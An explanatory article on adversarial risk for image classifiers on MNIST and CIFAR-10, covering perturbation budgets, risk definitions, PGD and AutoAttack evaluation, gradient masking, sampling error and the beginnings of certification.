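# Adversarial risk and clean accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

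## The two datasets and the definition of adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong when an adversary may alter each input within a stated limit. For images, researchers usually set the limit low enough that a person would still label the altered image the same way. Ordinary neural networks have high adversarial risk. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits in the usual way. It labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack had altered the pixels. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody recount in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) that interest in them grew after Szegedy and colleagues found pairs of images that look the same to people but that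 networks label differently.

Much of the measurement since then has taken place on two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST consists of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, scanned as 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images, with one class for each digit. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, describe a training set of 60,000 images and a test set of 10,000, with no writer in common. Census Bureau employees wrote half of the digits in each set, and high-school students wrote the other half. The employees' digits are cleaner and easier to recognise. They are the first 5,000 test images, so an evaluation on only the first thousand uses only the easier digits.

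CIFAR-10 consists of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky, who made the dataset with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton from a much larger collection of tiny images, it has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks, which could fit either the automobile or the truck class, are in neither. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 for an MNIST image.

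Both datasets store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 in MNIST is blank paper and 1 is full ink. Some papers use both scales. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, allow changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, where 8 means 8/255, or about 0.031.

### Perturbations, norms and budgets

A perturbation δ is a list of numbers, one for each value in an image x. The adversary adds δ to the image and gives the classifier x + δ. Most papers measure the size of δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σδᵢ²). The adversary may only use perturbations whose norm is at most ε, which is called the budget.

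On MNIST, the usual perturbation budget is 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, it is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) set these two CIFAR-10 values for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers.

The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different sets of perturbations, and neither set contains the other. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the adversary may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps. Changing every value by the maximum gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Under the ℓ2 budget, the adversary could change a single value by half of the full scale, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits. Spread evenly over the image, the same ℓ2 budget allows a change of only a little over two steps per value. A robust accuracy is therefore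 usable only when reported with its norm and budget.

Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier work, where they had been chosen so that the true label should stay the same everywhere within the budget. MNIST tolerates the larger budget because its images are nearly black and white. With a budget of 0.3, a blank pixel cannot get darker than 0.3 and a fully inked one cannot get lighter than 0.7, so the stroke still stands out. Photographs, with their fine shading, lack this margin of contrast. Mądry and colleagues also point out a hard limit on the budget. An adversary that may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the label from that. A classifier must give the grey image a single label, so on CIFAR-10, where each class holds a tenth of the test images, it is right for at most 10% of them.

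In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues note that researchers have studied rotations, translations and smooth deformations as well as small changes in pixel values. They consider the right choice specific to each application. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp perturbations, which include ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, necessary but not sufficient.

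### Adversarial risk and robust accuracy

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier f gives to the image x, and y for the correct label. The 0-1 loss is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. Adversarial risk is the expected value of the worst 0-1 loss that the adversary can bring about within the budget:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

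The maximum sits inside the expectation, so the adversary chooses a perturbation for each image separately. The adversary also knows the classifier completely. An image counts as an error if even one allowed perturbation leads to a wrong label. In tests with blur or noise, by contrast, no one is trying to make the classifier fail, and Croce and colleagues average the accuracy over types and strengths of corruption. Adversarial risk depends only on whether a harmful perturbation exists, and Diochnos and colleagues stress that finding one may be computationally infeasible.

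Under this definition, adversarial risk equals the ordinary error rate when the perturbation budget is zero. It never decreases as the budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

Robust accuracy is one minus adversarial risk, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Averaging over the 10,000 test images estimates the expectation in the risk, with a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points when the risk is near 25%. The maximum over perturbations is a larger difficulty, because computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Published robust accuracies therefore normally give the share of images classified correctly under the attacks that were tried, which is an upper bound on the true figure.

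The same expression also serves as a recipe for training. The 0-1 loss is no help there, because it jumps from 0 to 1 and gives a network no direction in which to improve, so Mądry and colleagues put a smooth loss L in its place, such as the cross-entropy with which networks ordinarily learn, and look for the network parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

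This is a min-max problem, and adversarial training solves it approximately. For each batch of training images, the trainer first performs the inner maximisation by holding the network fixed and searching within the budget for the perturbations that raise the loss most. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues take seven small gradient steps on the pixels. The trainer then takes one step of the outer minimisation, updating the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Because this changes the network, the search has to start again for the next batch, which makes the method slow. The task is also harder to learn than ordinary classification, since the boundary between two classes has to avoid a whole region around each image instead of a single point. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, networks that were too small ended up assigning every image to one fixed class, although the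 same networks learned well from unmodified images.

### Natural error and boundary error

Adversarial risk lumps together two sorts of failure. Some images get a wrong label before anybody touches them. Others get the correct label and lose it under some perturbation. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the share of the former natural error and the share of the latter boundary error, because a correctly labelled image that the adversary can flip must lie within ε of the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. No image can belong to both groups, and an image in neither is robustly correct. Hence

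$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

where R_rob is their symbol for adversarial risk. They state it for two classes, but the same sorting of images works for ten.

For example, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.60% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The classifier is an adversarially trained network with the extra filtering step from *MeanSparse* (2024). Its adversarial risk is 100 − 75.28 = 24.72%. Natural error makes up 100 − 93.60 = 6.40 percentage points of this, and boundary error makes up the remaining 18.32. Of the 10,000 test images, the classifier mislabels 640 unmodified and 1,832 more under attack, and it classifies the other 7,528 correctly even under attack.

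The count of 640 is more certain than the count of 1,832, because anyone can reproduce the first by running the classifier once. The 1,832 are the images for which the attack succeeded, and a better attack could also succeed on some of the other 7,528.

### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

The clean–robust gap is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, here 93.60 − 75.28 = 18.32 percentage points. It is the same quantity as the boundary error, and it compares one classifier under two conditions. People who ask about the trade-off between robustness and accuracy usually want to know how much clean accuracy they lose by choosing a robust classifier over a standard model, meaning one trained without any defence. Measuring this clean-accuracy drop requires two classifiers. For the network above, the drop is 99.50 − 93.60 = 5.90 points against the best standard model in Bunzel's collection and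 5.30 points against the median one, which has 98.90% clean accuracy. Bunzel complains that papers on robust classifiers report clean and robust accuracy side by side but rarely give the standard model's clean accuracy, which is needed to calculate the drop.

The difference is clear in the networks of Mądry and colleagues, who trained the same architectures with and without the defence. The table places their figures above those of the classifier from Bunzel's list. Accuracies are in per cent and both gaps are in percentage points.

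| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean–robust gap | Clean-accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 99.2 | 6.4 (one-step attack only) | 92.8 or more | 0, by definition |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.8 | 89.3 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 2017 | 87.3 | 45.8 | 41.5 | 7.9 (standard: 95.2) |
| CIFAR-10, Bunzel's most robust entry | 93.60 | 75.28 | 18.32 | 5.90 (best standard: 99.50) |

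The standard MNIST network has a very large gap between clean and robust accuracy, but loses no clean accuracy. Adversarial training closed most of that gap and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Treating the 41.5-point gap in the third row as the clean accuracy lost to robustness would overstate that loss about fivefold.

### Which label should count as correct?

The usual definition compares the classifier's answer on the altered image with the label of the original. This is fair as long as the alteration doesn't change the true label, but Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) object in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that it can. If two images within ε of each other belong to different classes, a classifier that labels both correctly has to change its answer between them, and this definition counts that correct change as an error.

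Suggala and colleagues revise the definition by adding a reference classifier g, which for images would be human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if f agrees with g on the original image, g gives the same answer before and after the change, and f disagrees with g on the changed image. Mistakes that f makes on unmodified images therefore count only toward the ordinary error rate. For the classifier with 93.60% clean accuracy, adversarial risk under this definition would be 18.32% instead of 24.72%, provided that no perturbation within 8/255 changes the true class of any test image.

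Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in the literature by what each compares with the classifier's answer on the altered image. The usual definition, which they call "corrupted instance", uses the true label of the original image. The prediction-change definition uses the classifier's own answer on the original. The error-region definition, which they favour, uses the true label of the altered image, so the adversary succeeds if it can reach any point within the budget that the classifier mislabels.

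With a large enough perturbation budget, an adversary could close the top of an open-topped 4 in an MNIST test image so that people would read it as a 9. The table shows whether the altered image counts as a success for the adversary.

| What happens to the 4 | Usual definition | Error region | Prediction change | Suggala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still reads as a 4; classifier switches from 4 to 9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
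| Now reads as a 9; classifier switches from 4 to 9 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Now reads as a 9; classifier stays with 4 | no | yes | no | no |
| Still reads as a 4; classifier said 9 from the start and stays with it | yes | yes | no | no |

All four agree only in the top row. In the second row, the classifier does what a careful person would do, but the usual definition counts this as a failure. In the third row, the classifier keeps an answer that is no longer correct, but the usual definition counts it as robust.

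Either fault can become extreme in artificial examples. Zhang and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments of width ε whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a segment with the other label, so its boundary error and adversarial risk are both 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong on half of the line, but its answer never changes, so its adversarial risk is lower, at 50%. The error-region definition reverses the order, with a risk of 0% for the correct classifier and 100% for the constant one. Under the definition of Suggala and colleagues, both have an adversarial risk of zero and differ only in their ordinary error rate.

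Diochnos and colleagues found the opposite fault, overestimated robustness, for rules that answer "yes" only when every feature on a list is present. Suppose the true rule lists 4 features, the learned rule lists 100, and the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones. By their formulas, an adversary must flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, which makes the rule look very robust. But at most 5 flips are enough to reach an input where the learned rule is wrong, because switching on the true rule's 4 features makes the correct answer "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no".

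On MNIST and CIFAR-10, if no allowed perturbation changes the true label, the usual and error-region definitions coincide, and Suggala and colleagues' version differs from them only by leaving out the natural error. Prediction change still differs for images that the classifier already gets wrong. In the worked example, it would give a risk between 18.32% and 24.72%, depending on how many of the 640 mislabelled photographs an adversary can move to a different label. So the choice of definition makes a serious difference only where an allowed perturbation can change the true label. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study by Sharif and colleagues which suggests that this happens on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ changes above 0.1, about three times the customary 8/255. For the customary budgets, Suggala and colleagues found the question still open.

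Leaderboards such as that of Croce and colleagues use the original label, and they seem to have no practical alternative. The test set supplies that label for every image, but a person would have to look at each altered image to determine its true label.

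## Estimating adversarial risk with attacks

Computing adversarial risk exactly requires determining, for every test image, whether any allowed perturbation produces a wrong label. There are too many perturbations to try them all. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which gives up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images. Even if every value must move by the full budget, up or down, there are 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, perturbations. A linear classifier with two classes doesn't require this search, because its weights determine the worst direction for each value separately. In a deep network, the effect of changing one value depends on all the others, and Mądry and colleagues found many separate local maxima of the loss within the budget around a single image.

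Researchers therefore use attacks, which search a limited number of perturbations for one that makes the classifier fail. When an attack succeeds, anyone can confirm the error by running the classifier on the altered image. When it fails, such a perturbation may still exist, so an attack gives only a lower bound on the adversarial risk for the test images, and the reported robust accuracy is an upper bound.

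*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the difference between the true adversarial risk and the risk measured with an attack the classifier's "obscurity" to that attack. Ordinary test error has no counterpart to obscurity, because the average error on held-out images is an unbiased estimate of the true error. A high robust accuracy can mean either that a classifier has few adversarial examples or that it has many that the attack failed to find.

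### From a single step to projected gradient descent

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest attack of this type, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

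$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m to explain why the fast gradient sign method works. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn. With thousands of inputs, changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its contributions mostly cancel.

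For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the single step gives the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell MNIST 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. For a deep network, the accuracy of the step depends on how close to linear the loss is out to the edge of the budget.

The obvious improvement is to take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the basic iterative method, and the projected gradient descent (PGD) of Mądry and colleagues is essentially the same procedure with an optional random start. PGD works as follows under an ℓ∞ budget:

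1. The attack adds a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. It calculates the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. It keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so that every value will move by the same amount.
4. It moves each value by a step α in the direction of that sign.
5. It projects the result back into the allowed set, by moving any value that is now more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted one. Values below 0 or above 1 likewise return to the scale.

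The attack repeats everything after the random start for a fixed number of iterations. It may then restart from another random point, and the image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds. Suppose a pixel value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The random start might put the value at 105. Two upward steps take it to 107 and then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the gradient later changes sign because other pixels have moved, the value comes down again, a correction the single-step method cannot make.

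More extensive searches for adversarial examples lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, even though the networks themselves did not change. On MNIST, their network kept 95.6% accuracy against the single-step attack, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% against 100 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding network's accuracy fell from 56.1% after a single step to 50.0% after 7 steps and 45.8% after 20.

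Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that PGD came close to the worst case for their own networks. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different local maxima of the loss, but the loss values were very similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better perturbations, though they granted that isolated higher maxima could exist.

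Restarts still have some effect. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports 57.4% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network and 57.2% under an attack with 100 steps and no restarts. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 of the test images and got 52.9%.

### AutoAttack

PGD requires the evaluator, who often also designed the defence, to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks whose settings are fixed to avoid these choices.

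The first is Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and Croce and Hein found that its loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so running many steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole allowed set. At fixed checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far.

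The second attack is Auto-PGD with a different loss. Cross-entropy has a numerical weakness. When a network gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A network can get into this state merely by having large logits, the raw class scores before their conversion into probabilities. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 changes none of the network's decisions, but it can disable the attack. Croce and Hein therefore introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

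$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, m is the largest logit of any wrong class, and s₁ and s₃ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image. Multiplying all logits by the same factor or adding the same number to each doesn't change the loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims for one wrong class at a time. AutoAttack runs this version nine times per image, which covers every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

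The third attack is FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and AutoAttack counts the attack as successful if that perturbation is within the budget. FAB approximates the decision boundary near the image from the gradients of the logits, again for nine target classes.

The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and needs only the classifier's output scores. It tries random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It can make up to 5,000 queries per image.

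An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly before any attack and after each of the four attacks. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks, each named after the researchers who proposed its defence. All figures are accuracies in per cent, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
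|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |

For Carmon and colleagues' network, which is adversarially trained with additional data, the DLR attack alone gives nearly the same estimate as all four attacks combined. The other networks show why AutoAttack has four components. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy barely lowered the accuracy of Atzmon and colleagues' network, but when Croce and Hein divided that network's logits by a constant, ordinary PGD with the same loss gave a much more accurate estimate. FAB found no adversarial examples for Xiao and colleagues' network, while Square, which doesn't use gradients,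 did better than every other attack. In the last row, the combined figure is lower than that of any single attack. FAB left 2,910 of the 10,000 test images correctly classified, but other attacks succeeded on 217 of those.

Switching from cross-entropy to the DLR loss lowered average robust accuracy by about 4.4 to 5.5 percentage points, while the new step-size rule lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. Over 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD, which uses the new rule, reduced it to 54.00% and 48.53%.

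Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks that don't use randomness, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two datasets with more classes. In 48 cases, the robust accuracy was lower than originally reported. It was more than 10 points lower in 13 cases and more than 30 points lower in 8. In the remaining case, the reported figure came from PGD with 180 restarts, and AutoAttack's estimate was 0.03 points higher. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the estimate fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Their conjecture about PGD was fairly accurate for networks trained on PGD examples, but it would have been unreliable for many of the others.

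One of the MNIST networks allows a check on AutoAttack because it was trained so that its robustness could be proved. Its certified accuracy, the share of test images proven to be classified correctly under every allowed perturbation, was 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The true robust accuracy on the test set must lie between the two, so AutoAttack overestimated it by at most 0.64 percentage points. The defence's own paper had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%.

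### Gradient masking

The largest corrections usually concern defences that rely on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at the machine-learning conference ICLR, all presented as robust against an adversary with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

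Some defences mask gradients by including an operation that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for brighter pixels. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues calculated gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding, while still classifying with the real one, and the accuracy fell to 30%, lower than for adversarial training without the encoding. They attribute this to the use of a weak attack in training, which prepared the network only for weak attacks.

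Purifying defences clean up an image before classifying it. PixelDefend uses a generative model to look for a more probable image close to the input. This takes a long chain of computations, through which gradients vanish, and the PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical. It reported 46% robust accuracy with an ordinary classifier. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by approximating the gradient. Uesato and colleagues used an attack that needs no gradients. It estimates a useful direction for changing the image by comparing the classifier's outputs after small random changes. They report a higher initial accuracy for PixelDefend, 75%, but their attack also reduced it to below 10%. Two unrelated methods therefore show that the purification provided little protection.

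Randomised defences make the gradient differ from one calculation to the next. Stochastic activation pruning, for instance, switches off randomly chosen parts of the network each time it runs. The original evaluation used a single gradient step based on one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Accuracy stayed below 10% even when they counted an image as misclassified only if the network got it wrong ten times out of ten.

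Here are four CIFAR-10 defences before and after re-evaluation, all for ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy (%) | After re-evaluation (%) | Re-evaluated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 | Athalye and colleagues, 2018 |
| PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier | 46 | 9 | Athalye and colleagues, 2018 |
| Network of Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 26.93 | Croce and Hein, 2020 |
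| JEM-10, a randomised defence | 47.6 | 9.92 | Croce and Hein, 2020 |

Attacks can also overestimate the risk of a randomised classifier, because the argument that they can only underestimate it relies on the same image always getting the same label. If a classifier labels an unmodified image correctly 99% of the time, and an evaluator queries it 100 times and counts a single wrong answer as a successful attack, the image has a 63% chance of failing even though no pixel has changed. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) warns that running a series of attacks on one image can lower the measured accuracy in this way. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein therefore averaged the accuracy over five runs and, for each image, used the attack that did best on average.

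Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking, each of which is a result that should not occur if the attack is working properly:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
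- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone had broken it. Its reported accuracy was 80% against an attack on the network itself, but only 67% against images made to fool a different network.

The same sign appears in milder form on MNIST. In the tests of Croce and Hein, Square was the strongest or joint strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks. On the network from Mądry and colleagues, it reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 90.57%. The attacks had different amounts of computation, so this alone doesn't show masking, but it suggests that MNIST robust accuracies measured only with gradient attacks are one or two percentage points too high.

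The absence of all five signs is weak evidence against gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list might not cover every case, but it became common to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. Accuracy that stops falling as the number of PGD steps grows does not rule out masking either, because it would also level off if the attack had become stuck. Some evaluations still infer from this levelling off that there is no masking, including the 2023 paper on stochastic smoothing, which compares 100 steps with 1,000.

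### Weak attacks and lack of adaptation

An evaluation can also overestimate robustness if the attack is weak, even without gradient masking. A common example is the transfer attack, in which the evaluator makes adversarial images for one network and tries them on another, hoping that the two share weaknesses. Mądry and colleagues measured how much transfer attacks can understate the risk. Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 45.8% against PGD images made for the network itself, 64.2% against those made for a separately trained copy, and 86.0% against those made for a standard model.

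Uesato and colleagues suggest judging an evaluation by whether it would detect adversarial examples if the classifier had any. Many transfer attacks fail this test, because an image that fools one network may not fool the other, however long the search runs. They also point out that researchers who develop defences by improving their scores against a particular attack may end up with classifiers that defeat the attack but have as many adversarial examples as before.

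The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. Even these attacks often underestimate adversarial risk. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the researchers who proposed them had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

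AutoAttack is fully automatic, and Croce and Hein describe it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. It works well where gradients are informative. The RobustBench leaderboard, which relies on it, therefore generally excludes classifiers with zero gradients, randomised classifiers and those that run an optimisation loop for each image. A large error of the kind that affected PixelDefend is much less likely for the adversarially trained networks that remain, but a good AutoAttack score is weak evidence that a new purifying defence is robust.

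### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. Much of the recent work on evaluation tries to reduce the computation needed for testing or to check the attacks themselves.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench, a benchmark that compares gradient-based attacks on the same networks. Each attack gets the same number of passes through the network, so none gains an advantage by running longer. AttackBench scores each attack by how close it comes to the smallest successful perturbations that any of the tested attacks found. This is more informative than a success rate at one perturbation budget, but if all the attacks miss the same smaller perturbations, all their scores will be too good.

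*Auto-ART* (2026) runs automatic checks for gradient masking before the full evaluation. One check compares the results of attacks with and without access to the network's internals, and triggers if they differ by more than a threshold. Its developers tested it on ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with listed robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69%. Given the objections of Popovic and colleagues, such checks are better suited to flagging a suspicious defence than to clearing one.

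Other papers save computation by running fewer attacks or using fewer test images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, which it found much less effective than the other attacks on its networks, and used a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. Leaving out FAB probably matters little for ordinary adversarially trained networks. FAB, Square and Auto-PGD on cross-entropy together lowered the DLR result by only 0.01 points for Carmon and colleagues' network in the table above, but by 2.80 points for Wang and Zhang's network, where FAB was the strongest single attack. The effect of using a quarter of the images is easier to calculate.

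### Sampling error and the shared test set

The test images are a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. If a share p of n randomly chosen images is still classified correctly under the attacks, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 75% robust accuracy, the standard errors are as follows.

| Test images | Standard error (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
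| 10,000 | 0.43 | ±0.85 |
| 2,500 | 0.87 | ±1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | ±2.7 |

The last row also applies to the 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images of a single class. In the example with 1,000 restarts, the standard error on 1,000 images is about 1.6 points. The drop from 57.4% to 52.9% is nearly three times as large, so it is probably real. AutoAttack gave 54.92% for the same network on all 10,000 images, which could easily differ from 52.9% by chance. The formula assumes that the images were selected at random, but the first thousand MNIST images were not.

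Sampling error can raise or lower the estimate, and it shrinks as the number of images grows. For a classifier without randomness, the error from a weak attack always makes the classifier look more robust than it is, and more images don't reduce it. In practice, this error has also been much larger than sampling error. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the median drop from the reported robust accuracy was 4.0 points, about nine times the standard error for the full test set.

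Comparisons between two classifiers can be more precise than the table suggests if both are tested on the same images. Suppose that, out of 10,000 test images, 300 are classified correctly under attack only by classifier A and 200 only by classifier B. A then leads by one percentage point. Images on which the two agree don't affect the difference, and its standard error is about 0.22 points. With separate test sets of the same size and robust accuracies near 75%, the standard error would be about 0.61 points, and the same lead would be unconvincing.

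Researchers have shared one test set for years and choose between designs partly by their results on its 10,000 images, so the published winner is likely to have had some luck. If twenty classifiers all had a true robust accuracy of 75%, with independent sampling errors, the best of them would score about 0.8 percentage points too high on average. The real effect of choosing among twenty is probably smaller, because images that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for the others. The effect grows with the number of designs that people try, including unpublished ones, which nobody counts. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares faster forms of adversarial training, refers to recent evidence that training on very large sets of synthetic images can also bias robustness estimates upwards.

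Adversarial risk is defined by the worst perturbation for each image, so tuning an attack on the test images only brings the estimate closer to the true risk. Reusing an attack while developing a defence, however, is a problem. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a test set, because anyone who changes the defence after seeing the result needs a new attack. AutoAttack is open to this problem because it is public and its settings are fixed, so developers can run it on the same 10,000 images after every change to a defence.

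## Proving an upper limit on adversarial risk

Certification can prove for some images that no allowed perturbation changes the label, which a failed attack cannot do. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are correctly labelled and have such a proof. Other images may also be robust, so one minus certified accuracy is an upper limit on the adversarial risk for the test images. For example, if a classifier has 65% certified accuracy and 68% accuracy under attack, the risk on those images is between 32% and 35%.

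*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a program that takes a classifier, an image and a budget, and either proves that the predicted label cannot change within that budget or returns "unknown". Given enough time, a complete verifier also finds a counterexample whenever one exists. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate only guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every copy altered within the budget. Test images come with correct labels, so such cases don't count towards certified accuracy, but a new photograph has no label to check against.

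### Interval bound propagation

A margin is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of one wrong class, and the classifier is right when all its margins are positive. A verifier computes a lower bound on each margin over all allowed perturbations and certifies the image if every bound is above zero.

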